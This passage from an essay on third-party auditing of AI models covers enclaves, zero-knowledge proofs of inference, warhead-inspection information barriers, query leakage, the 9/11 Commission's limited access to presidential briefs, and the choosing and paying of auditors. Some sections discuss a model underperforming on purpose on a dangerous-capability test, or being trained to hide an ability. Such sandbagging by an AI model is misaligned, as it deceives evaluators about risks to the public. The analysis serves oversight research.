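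Data can also leak outside the enclave. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign in which a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and waited for somebody to use them. A marketplace for AI models then disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs only enclave-based services. Customers had chosen that provider for its secrecy, though the disconnection doesn't mean anybody broke into an enclave.

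The evaluator could reduce these risks by running the 200-question test on a machine that neither side owns, in a building where both can watch who touches it. Schnabl and colleagues point out that the two sides could also repeat the test on another manufacturer's hardware. This would make the result harder to fake but the secrets easier to steal, because a flaw in either machine could expose them.

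### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true while revealing nothing else about the data behind it, and it needs no special chip. Here the statement would be that a particular model answered fewer than 40 of these 200 questions correctly.

The developer has to produce the proof, and to do that it must run the questions through the model. So the method hides the model from the evaluator but does not hide the questions from the developer. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, avoided the problem by using public test questions. In the case here the evaluator would have to show the developer the questions, although both could still hide them from everyone else:

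1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, so it cannot train this model on the questions later.
2. The evaluator publishes a commitment to the questions and answer key, then sends them to the developer.
3. The developer runs the model and records every intermediate number in the calculation.
4. The developer turns this record into polynomials (formulas that pass through all the recorded numbers) and commits to them.
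5. The developer reveals the value of the polynomials at a few random points, and shows that these values fit together as the model's arithmetic requires.
6. Anyone can check the proof without the weights or the questions.

Checking a few random points is enough because two different polynomials rarely agree. Two different straight lines cross at most once. If an honest record gave one line and a false record gave another, a checker who compared them at a point picked at random from a million would notice the difference at least 999,999 times in a million. Real proofs use more complicated polynomials, which can agree at more points, but they also pick from a far larger set of points. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the chance that a false proof passes at about 1 in 10<sup>31</sup> for each attempt, under standard assumptions. The developer can't choose convenient points, because a hash of its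 own commitments determines them. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the developer mixes in random numbers so that the revealed values disclose nothing about the secret data.

Until recently such proofs were much too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of about 23 days of preparation, then about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). The estimate assumes that zkLLM, a 2024 system, proves each token separately. Solberg calculates that his system, Sable, is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. He also describes Anthropic's FlashProve. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a method that needs less computation and proves only part of the calculation.

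| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion parameters | Every token in a sequence of 4,096 | 92.5 seconds on one GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | By default, the one token that follows a passage of 1,024 | About 111 tokens a second on one GPU |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters | Five of the 163 parts of the calculation, for at most eight tokens | 1,259 seconds without a GPU |

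A Sable proof for a 4,096-token sequence costs about 6.4 cents. If each of the 200 questions and its answer filled a sequence of that length, the proofs would take about five hours on one GPU and cost about $13. The evaluator would need to download about 28 gigabytes of proofs and spend about an hour checking them on one processor core. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason to refuse a proof for a model of this size.

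Sable is not zero-knowledge, however, and Solberg recommends it only for models whose weights are already public. The developer here would need something like FlashProve, which hides the weights. At the speed in the table, FlashProve could prove one-token answers to 200 questions of 1,024 tokens each in about half an hour. Longer answers would need more proofs, or a setting that checks every token of a stored reply but does so less strictly.

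Without a GPU, even small models are slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large with only 16 tokens of text, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports 57 tokens a minute for a model with 0.27 billion parameters. All of these measurements used open models, and a developer's best closed model may well be larger.

Partial proofs save time but are weaker evidence. *Seal, Then Sample* checks two fixed parts of the calculation and three chosen at random from the other 161. If the developer falsified just one of those 161 parts, the evaluator would have about a 2% chance of catching it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes an even faster method, in which the evaluator checks the numbers along one path through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds, while an older complete proof of a model with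 7 billion parameters took 388 seconds to produce. A spot check like this could probably catch a developer who ran the wrong model, but a few altered answers would be much harder to detect.

All the larger systems also have to replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary calculations give slightly different results on different machines. Sable's whole-number copy of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Solberg found that whole-number copies of two newer models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a knowledge test, or about three questions out of 200. If the developer proves a score of 38 for the copy, the original might have scored 41.

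### How warhead inspectors get a yes or no

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. A country that dismantles warheads under a treaty wants to prove that they are real without revealing their design. According to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010), inspectors also have a duty not to acquire information that could help spread nuclear weapons, and the host has a duty to keep it from them.

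An information barrier is a sealed instrument that measures a secret object and shows only whether it passes an agreed test. In the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research*, the test is whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds a threshold. This ratio is much higher in weapons plutonium than in plutonium from a power reactor. The host puts the object in a closed container, a detector records its gamma rays, and a computer inside the barrier calculates the ratio. The inspectors see a green or red light but not the gamma-ray readings, which could reveal something about the weapon.

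Each side has a reason to distrust the instrument, because the host could rig it to show green every time and the inspectors could hide a memory chip in it. Britain and Norway therefore developed theirs together. A common proposal is to make several copies, let the inspectors choose one at random for the measurement, and let them take another apart. Both sides can also test the instrument with plutonium samples whose ratio is not secret.

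A 1989 experiment showed why inspectors need a barrier. American scientists measured a Soviet cruise missile warhead aboard a ship on the Black Sea and later published the gamma-ray readings. They clearly detected plutonium, but also recorded far more than an inspector would need. In 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated a system with such a barrier to a Russian delegation. The system measured a plutonium component from a real weapon and showed that it passed, using only lights for six properties, including the plutonium's mass, age and isotope ratio.

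Britain and Norway also held two exercises on managing inspectors' access. The UK government describes a scenario in which one imaginary country dismantles a class of warhead and another, which has no nuclear weapons, verifies the dismantlement. Norway played the nuclear power, and the exercises used radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium so that nobody handled real weapon secrets.

These trials suggest that inspectors can use a barrier to answer a narrow question well. But a suitable piece of weapons plutonium would pass the ratio test even if it had never been part of a warhead. To confirm that the object in the container came from a real weapon, inspectors need other evidence, such as seals, cameras and records that track it from the missile. Neither the Los Alamos demonstration nor the exercises solved this problem.

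AI evaluators could copy the practice of testing the instrument on something known. Before loading the secret model, the two sides could run the same program on an open model with public questions. If the program gave the wrong answer, they would find out without having risked a secret.

### Eight answers reveal the exact score

A single "yes" reveals little about the model's score, because it leaves 40 possibilities, from 0 to 39. But if the evaluator can repeat the test with different thresholds, it can soon work out the exact score.

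| Query | Is the score below… | Answer | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100? | Yes | 0–99 |
| 2 | 50? | Yes | 0–49 |
| 3 | 25? | No | 25–49 |
| 4 | 37? | Yes | 25–36 |
| 5 | 31? | No | 31–36 |
| 6 | 34? | Yes | 31–33 |
| 7 | 32? | No | 32–33 |
| 8 | 33? | No | 33 |

There are 201 possible scores, from 0 to 200. Each answer can at best halve the possibilities, so seven answers can separate only 128 scores (2<sup>7</sup>), but eight can separate 256 and are always enough.

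The exact score may not be very sensitive, but the same trick can reveal information that is. An evaluator who can change the questions could run the test 200 times, with one question each time, and learn exactly which steps in making a weapon the model understands. If the certificates were public, anyone who knew the questions could learn this too.

The developer can also use repeated tests to learn about the questions. If it suspects that a certain question is in the set, it could submit a fake model that answers that question correctly and all others with nonsense. If the threshold is one correct answer, a "no" means that the suspected question is there. Fixing the threshold at 40 makes this harder but not impossible. A developer whose model scored exactly 39 could teach it the answer to one more question and see whether "yes" changed to "no."

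The simplest defense is to limit the number of queries. The two sides fix the model, the questions and the threshold, and agree to run the test once. If they need more runs, they can work out in advance the most that the answers could reveal. For example, three yes-or-no answers can sort the possible secrets into at most eight groups.

An enclave is badly suited to enforcing the limit on queries. Schnabl and colleagues start a fresh enclave each time so that no secrets remain from the last run, but this also erases any record of how many queries have been answered. If the count is kept only inside the enclave, whoever runs the machine can reset it by restarting the enclave. OpenMined's software requires approval from both sides before any code runs, so either side can keep its own count and refuse another run. The evaluator can also retire the questions afterward.

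Another defense is to add a small random number to the score before comparing it with the threshold. This obscures the effect of any one question, but a model with 37 correct answers might then fail while one with 42 passed. Anyone who could repeat the test many times could also average out the randomness, so the number of tests would still need a limit. For a one-time safety claim, an exact answer seems better.

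Repeated use can also weaken cryptographic proofs. Solberg estimates that proofs like Sable's, which are not zero-knowledge, would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. At one proof per question, the developer would reach that number after 100 rounds of this test. FlashProve is designed to prevent such leaks, but each commitment to the weights can serve at most 688,127 batches.

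### What a certified "yes" leaves open

An enclave or a proof can show that a program counted fewer than 40 correct answers, but not that the questions were any good. If the answer key is wrong about a question, the program will mark a correct answer as a mistake, which helps this developer. A small test is also imprecise. A model that scores 39 out of 200 could plausibly get anywhere from about 14% to 25% of similar questions right. The evaluator should have experts who did not write the questions check both the questions and the key, and should publish how the experts did it.

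The meaning of a certified "yes" also depends on the question format. If the questions were multiple-choice with four options, a model that guessed would get about 50 right and would score below 40 only about 4% of the time, so a "yes" would be a reason to suspect that the model was failing on purpose.

A low score also does not show that the model did its best. The model may have refused to answer, or the developer may have trained it to do badly on this subject. The developer's own code could add an instruction to give vague answers, which is one reason to worry about code that outsiders cannot inspect. The score may also be low by accident. When Schnabl and colleagues left out responses that their program could not read, their model's score rose from 51.4% to 57.4%, so roughly one response in ten was unreadable. With the same failure rate, a model that knew the answers to 44 of the 200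 questions would score about 39, and the developer's claim would pass.

An evaluator can write the prompts and ask for a version of the model with fewer safeguards, but somebody still has to read the transcripts to tell whether the model lacked the knowledge, refused to answer, or formatted its answer badly. AVERI's arrangement with Google is a good compromise, because the evaluator read the answers and the developer did not. Transcripts are less useful for showing whether the developer trained the model to hide an ability, or whether its own testers got better results with different prompts. For that, the evaluator needs to see training records and talk to staff.

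The certificate also applies only to the model file that the developer loaded, which may not be the one its customers use. Schnabl and colleagues propose a partial solution in which the developer also runs its public service in enclaves, and each answer comes with a certificate that links it to the tested model. If the developer loads a different model, the enclave will not start the service. This would be a real improvement, but the developer would need a new test after every update, and the model might do better with web search, other tools or more reasoning time than it did in the test. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing enclave-based services, although to protect users' prompts and not for audits.

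Enclaves for customers would also reveal nothing about models that only the company's employees use. The evaluator would have to ask the engineers which versions the company runs internally and compare their answers with the company's records of what its computers were doing.

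## Who chooses the cleared readers and how many there should be

Even with an enclave, somebody has to choose who reads the transcripts and training records. If the company under examination chooses, it can pick a friendly reader or refuse an awkward one, and the public will find it hard to tell whether it refused for security or for convenience.

The White House had this kind of power in 2003, when the 9/11 Commission asked to read the President's Daily Briefs. Congress had created the commission the year before to explain why the government was so unprepared for al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001. Its members were five Republicans and five Democrats. All ten had the highest security clearance, according to the *Four Part Statement* (2004) by the Family Steering Committee, a group of victims' relatives. The dispute was therefore about which members had a need to know, and the White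 House was deciding this even though the briefs were evidence of what it had known itself.

### The agreement of November 2003

The President's Daily Brief was a set of six to eight short articles that the CIA prepared each day for the president and a handful of senior officials. The commission wanted the articles from the Clinton and Bush years that were relevant to the attacks, because they would show what warnings each president had received. Several hundred articles fit the request. According to CBS News' *Deal On 9/11 Papers*, President Bush resisted on the grounds that the writers had to feel comfortable that nobody would politicize their work or expose it unnecessarily.

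The two sides settled in November 2003. The 9/11 Commission's *Statement by the 9-11 Commission* (2003) gives the terms:

| Readers | What they could read |
|---|---|
| Commissioner Jamie Gorelick and Philip Zelikow, the commission's executive director | All of the several hundred articles |
| Thomas Kean, the chairman, and Lee Hamilton, the vice chairman | A core group of articles that were plainly critical to the investigation |
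| The other seven commissioners | A summary that the four readers wrote |

The White House kept the readers' notes in its own building and could review the summary before the seven saw it. If Gorelick and Zelikow found an important article outside the core group, they needed White House agreement to add it.

The commission subpoenaed the Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration and New York City. But its members voted down a subpoena to the CIA for the briefs, as UPI (2003) reported. In *9/11 Panel*, Kean and Hamilton (2003) argued that the choice was between conditional access and none. The White House would have fought a subpoena by claiming executive privilege, a president's right to keep advice confidential, and the case could have outlasted the commission.

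This argument is strong because the commission was due to report by 27 May 2004, so the White House could have lost in court and still kept the briefs out of the report. An AI auditor who has to finish before a model's release date is in the same weak position.

Kean and Hamilton also denied that the White House was editing the articles. The victims' relatives later counted at least four levels of editing. Both claims could be true, because the White House could leave every article intact and still control which ones Kean and Hamilton read and what the other seven learned about them.

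### Seven commissioners waiting for a summary

Max Cleland, a former Democratic senator, said he could no longer tell victims' families that the commission had full access. Tim Roemer, another Democrat, thought all ten commissioners should read the briefs or none should. Democracy Now!'s *9/11 Commissioners Protest White House Stonewalling* (2003) quotes both. Richard Ben-Veniste, also a Democrat, told reporters the plan was imperfect but gave the commission what it needed.

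The critics soon had better evidence. Eggen (2004) reported in *White House Holding Notes Taken by 9/11 Commission* at the end of January that the four readers had finished several weeks earlier but could not agree with the White House on how to share their summaries. Officials would not say what the objection was. The November terms had provided for only a "limited" review, but nobody had defined the limit or named anyone who could enforce it.

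Several members then suggested they would vote to subpoena the original briefs. On 10 February the White House relented and let all ten commissioners see what the four had written. According to a New York Times report that Daily Kos reposted, some members still wanted a subpoena, but a bipartisan majority voted against it.

The next day Kean and Hamilton discussed the material in PBS's *9/11 Probe*. Kean said that no single item had changed the whole investigation, but that the commission might have to question some witnesses again because of what the briefs contained. The commission learned this three months after the agreement, when it was already short of time and asking Congress for another 60 days. Hamilton said he would have preferred all ten members to read the briefs.

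The families also objected to the two people who read everything. Gorelick had been deputy attorney general under Clinton, and Zelikow had worked on Bush's transition team and written a book with Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser. The commission had interviewed both for its own investigation. The choice was still understandable, because people who know a subject well enough to read several hundred intelligence articles quickly have usually worked in the field. They also had ties to administrations of opposing parties, so each had some reason to notice what the other might overlook. But a third reader with no ties to either administration would have been useful.

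In 2008 nine of the ten commissioners defended Zelikow against criticism in a book by the journalist Philip Shenon, pointing out that their report had been unanimous (Former 9/11 Commissioners, 2008). The unanimity is modest evidence in his favor, since most of them had relied on a summary Zelikow helped write instead of reading the briefs themselves.

### What the final report disclosed

The best-known article in the briefs, dated 6 August 2001, was titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US." In May 2002 Bush's press secretary gave the title as "bin Laden determined to strike the United States," according to the National Security Archive (2004), a research group that campaigns for declassification. The missing "in" mattered because the specific threats in the president's briefings that spring had all been overseas. Someone summarizing a document can easily drop a word like that without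 meaning to mislead.

Bush released the article on 10 April 2004, two days after commissioners pressed Rice about it at a televised hearing. The commission reprinted it that summer in its final report, in a chapter called *The System Was Blinking Red*. Brackets mark three short deletions, which all seem to hide which foreign intelligence service supplied information. Readers also learned that the briefs contained more than 40 articles related to Bin Ladin between 20 January and 10 September 2001, and that this was the first devoted to a possible attack in the United States.

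The National Security Archive had argued that the government could publish the briefs with the sources blacked out. It pointed to ten briefs from the Johnson years that were already public, and to Zelikow's own remark in 2000 that withholding the entire series was "pernicious." A brief from 1967 is safer to publish than one from 2001, but the three small cuts in the August article suggest that the Archive was largely right.

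The commission could not declassify its own work. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026) explains that the commission's summary of the briefs stayed Top Secret in the George W. Bush Presidential Library. The government released the summary on 11 September 2026. The CIA released 71 products from the briefs on the same day, and the Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026) describes them as the material behind the summary.

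The summary is about 7,000 words, roughly 100 for each of the 71 products. The August article alone filled a page and a half. Seven commissioners had to trust that the four readers had summarized their sources fairly, and 22 years later historians can check. Historians still can't easily check what Gorelick and Zelikow left out, because the 71 products seem to be only a fraction of the several hundred articles.

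### Lawyers who read secrets for someone else

Courts have more experience than commissions of letting one person read secrets for another. In American criminal cases, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 sets the rules. A judge usually requires defense lawyers to have a clearance before they read classified evidence. The defendant usually has no clearance, so the lawyers cannot discuss that evidence with their client, who may be the only person able to spot a mistake in it. The government can also ask the judge, without the defense present, for permission to withhold a document or replace it with a summary.

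The defendant does have some protection, because the judge can dismiss the charges if the government refuses to disclose evidence that the judge considers necessary for a fair trial. The government must then choose between disclosing the evidence and risking dismissal. An AI company that publishes a safety claim and withholds the evidence faces no such choice, though a regulator could require it to withdraw the claim.

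British courts use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who represent a person's interests in hearings the person can't attend. Parliament created the role in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights found that a man facing deportation had no proper way to challenge secret evidence. A government law officer appoints the advocate, who is not responsible to the excluded person as an ordinary lawyer is.

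Special advocates can talk freely to the excluded person until they read the secret material. Afterward they need the court's permission, and the government sees the request, so a question such as "Were you in Leeds that week?" may reveal the defense's thinking to the other side. Advocates also have trouble finding cleared experts to contradict the government's. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights, and then Britain's highest court, held that the excluded person must at least learn enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions.

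An AI auditor acts for the public, which cannot give the auditor instructions. But the auditor could ask outside critics what to look for before opening the company's files, following the same timing as the advocates. After reading the files, the auditor will have new questions, perhaps for a virologist who has not seen the transcript. Someone other than the company should decide whether the auditor may send these questions, because reviewing them would show the company what the auditor suspects.

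### How many readers?

A small group of readers is easier to vet and makes a leak easier to trace. It may also persuade a nervous custodian to show more. Kean and Hamilton got access for four people to a file that the White House had been ready to fight in court to withhold. A few readers were clearly enough for a secret as easily lost as Magic.

Adding readers brings in different knowledge and makes it harder for a custodian to pick only people who will agree. The final report contains a good example of the harm narrow circulation can do. On 7 August 2001, a wider group of officials received a less sensitive version of an article the president had received the day before. This version left out the possible hijackings and the FBI's roughly 70 investigations related to Bin Ladin. The Attorney General and the FBI director were on the list for the wider version but not for the president's.

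To illustrate the trade-off with made-up numbers, suppose that each reader independently has a 1% chance of leaking a file and a 20% chance of spotting a particular error in it. With five readers, the chance of at least one leak is 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵), and the chance that all five miss the error is about 33% (0.8⁵).

| Readers | Chance of at least one leak | Chance that somebody spots the error |
|---|---|---|
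| 1 | 1.0% | 20% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 36% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 67% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 89% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 99% |
| 50 | 39.5% | Over 99.9% |

Going from one reader to five raises the chance of finding the error by 47 percentage points and the chance of a leak by about four. Going from 20 to 50 raises the chance of a leak by 21 points and barely changes the chance of finding the error. On these numbers, letting two people instead of ten read the full set of briefs would have cut the risk of a leak from 9.6% to 2.0%, but also the chance of catching an error from 89% to 36%.

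The best number of readers depends on how much harm a leak would do compared with a missed error. If the two are equally harmful, the best number is fifteen. If a leak is ten times worse, it is four, and if a leak is a hundred times worse, even one reader is too many. Test scores might reasonably go to fifteen outsiders, and full transcripts of weapons questions to about four. The weights of a dangerous model should go to nobody outside the company.

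The table also leaves out the people who can already read the file. If 200 employees have access, each with the same 1% risk, the chance of a leak is 86.6%. Adding five outsiders would raise it to 87.3%. A company that shares a transcript with so many of its own staff has a weak case for refusing it to five vetted auditors.

### When the readers are too alike

The calculation assumes that the readers are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose half of all errors depend on something all five readers take for granted, such as that a model planning to cheat would write about it in its reasoning. None of them can catch those errors. If each reader has a 40% chance of catching any other error, each still catches 20% of errors overall. But the five together catch only 46% instead of 67%, and no number of similar readers could catch more than half.

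Five readers from one firm may share assumptions, and they also share a boss who may want the company's business next year. A junior reader who finds something awkward may not get it into the report. Each reader might also assume that a colleague has checked the difficult part. If that lowers each person's chance of spotting the error from 20% to 5%, the chance that at least one of the five spots it is about 23%, hardly better than the 20% chance for one careful reader.

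The risk of a leak also depends on where the readers keep their copies. If five readers store them on one firm's server, a single break-in exposes everything. Spreading the copies across five firms' servers gives a thief more places to try. Reading the files on the company's own machines avoids most of this risk, but it lets the company see which files the readers open.

For a dangerous file, two readers from different organizations are probably better than five from one. They should read separately and write down their findings before they discuss them, so that one confident reader can't settle the matter early. At least one should have no professional reason to want the developer to succeed.

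### Who should choose and pay an AI auditor

Each of the six companies that agreed to hire auditors under the White House Accord will choose and pay its own. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

Some auditors object to this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls, agrees to a narrow review of them and then writes a favorable report. Her remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work starts and an independent review of the auditor's own work. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by another auditor, argues that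 a credible market would also protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. The gap in the accord is real, though both writers work for firms that sell audits and could gain from rules that require accredited firms.

There is good evidence from another industry that the method of payment matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues instead assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The economists changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much the payment alone contributed. A pollution reading is also much easier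 to recheck than a judgment that a model is safe.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several rules for AI in particular:

- Auditors must disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard contract terms stop companies from shopping around for a favorable auditor.
- People who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, wait for a period first.
- A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" can take away an auditor's accreditation. Its model is the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, and the government gives final approval to its standards.

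It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Some contributors work at METR and other organizations that already assess AI companies, so they are proposing rules for their own field.

Strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude most of the people who understand frontier models, because many of them have worked for a developer or have friends who do. The 9/11 Commission had the same problem with Gorelick and Zelikow. A sensible compromise would bar anyone with a current financial interest, require the rest to disclose their ties, and pair an insider with someone from outside the field.

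Developers have said less about letting others choose the evaluators. Anthropic wants independent evaluators, but it still decides which ones to invite, much as Stimson chose Clausen.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can already appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf, instead of leaving the choice of evaluators to the developer, and it can fine a company that refuses them access. It can order these evaluations only in certain circumstances, such as when the information a company has supplied is insufficient, so they are a backup to ordinary auditing.

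A public body could do more by approving a pool of auditors in advance, which would also leave time for clearances, and assigning them at random. But a government that approves auditors can also exclude its critics, as the revocation of Chris Krebs's clearance suggests. It would be safer for officials to approve the rules for joining the pool and leave individual decisions to a body that the White House can't easily dismiss.

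### Refusals and dissent

A company will sometimes have a fair reason to refuse an auditor, such as a recent job at a competitor or a history of careless security. At present an evaluator that a company turns away has nowhere to appeal, and the public may never hear about it. A workable appeal could be quite short:

1. The company gives its reason in writing within a few days.
2. The auditor answers.
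3. A person whom neither side employs decides, after seeing any sensitive evidence behind the objection.
4. If the refusal stands, the company gets the next auditor from the pool and cannot pick a replacement.
5. The final audit report records the refusal and the general reason for it.

The last step would discourage a company from objecting to one auditor after another. Under a similar rule in financial regulation, a listed American company that changes its auditor must publicly disclose certain recent disagreements with the departing auditor, who must state whether the company's account is correct.

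The readers also need a right to disagree publicly with the company and with each other. The company should be able to remove dangerous instructions and real trade secrets from a dissent, but not the fact of the dissent or its conclusion. If the reasons are too sensitive to publish, the dissenter could send them to a regulator and tell the public that they exist. Ferguson and Brewster had the right to dissent publicly in Congress in 1946, and their minority report showed exactly where they differed from the majority.

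Readers without legal powers can still threaten to resign. Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, co-chaired the commission that Bush appointed in 2004 to examine intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. The commission had no subpoena power, but Silberman had warned the White House that he and others would resign if it did not support them. The Washington Times (2005) reported that he occasionally had to remind officials of this threat, and that he considered it "a more effective sanction" than a subpoena.

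It helped that a federal judge's resignation would have been widely reported. An AI auditor whose confidentiality agreement covers the whole engagement may not be free to say that it has quit, so the contract should allow the auditor to announce that it has left and to say whether the company refused it evidence.
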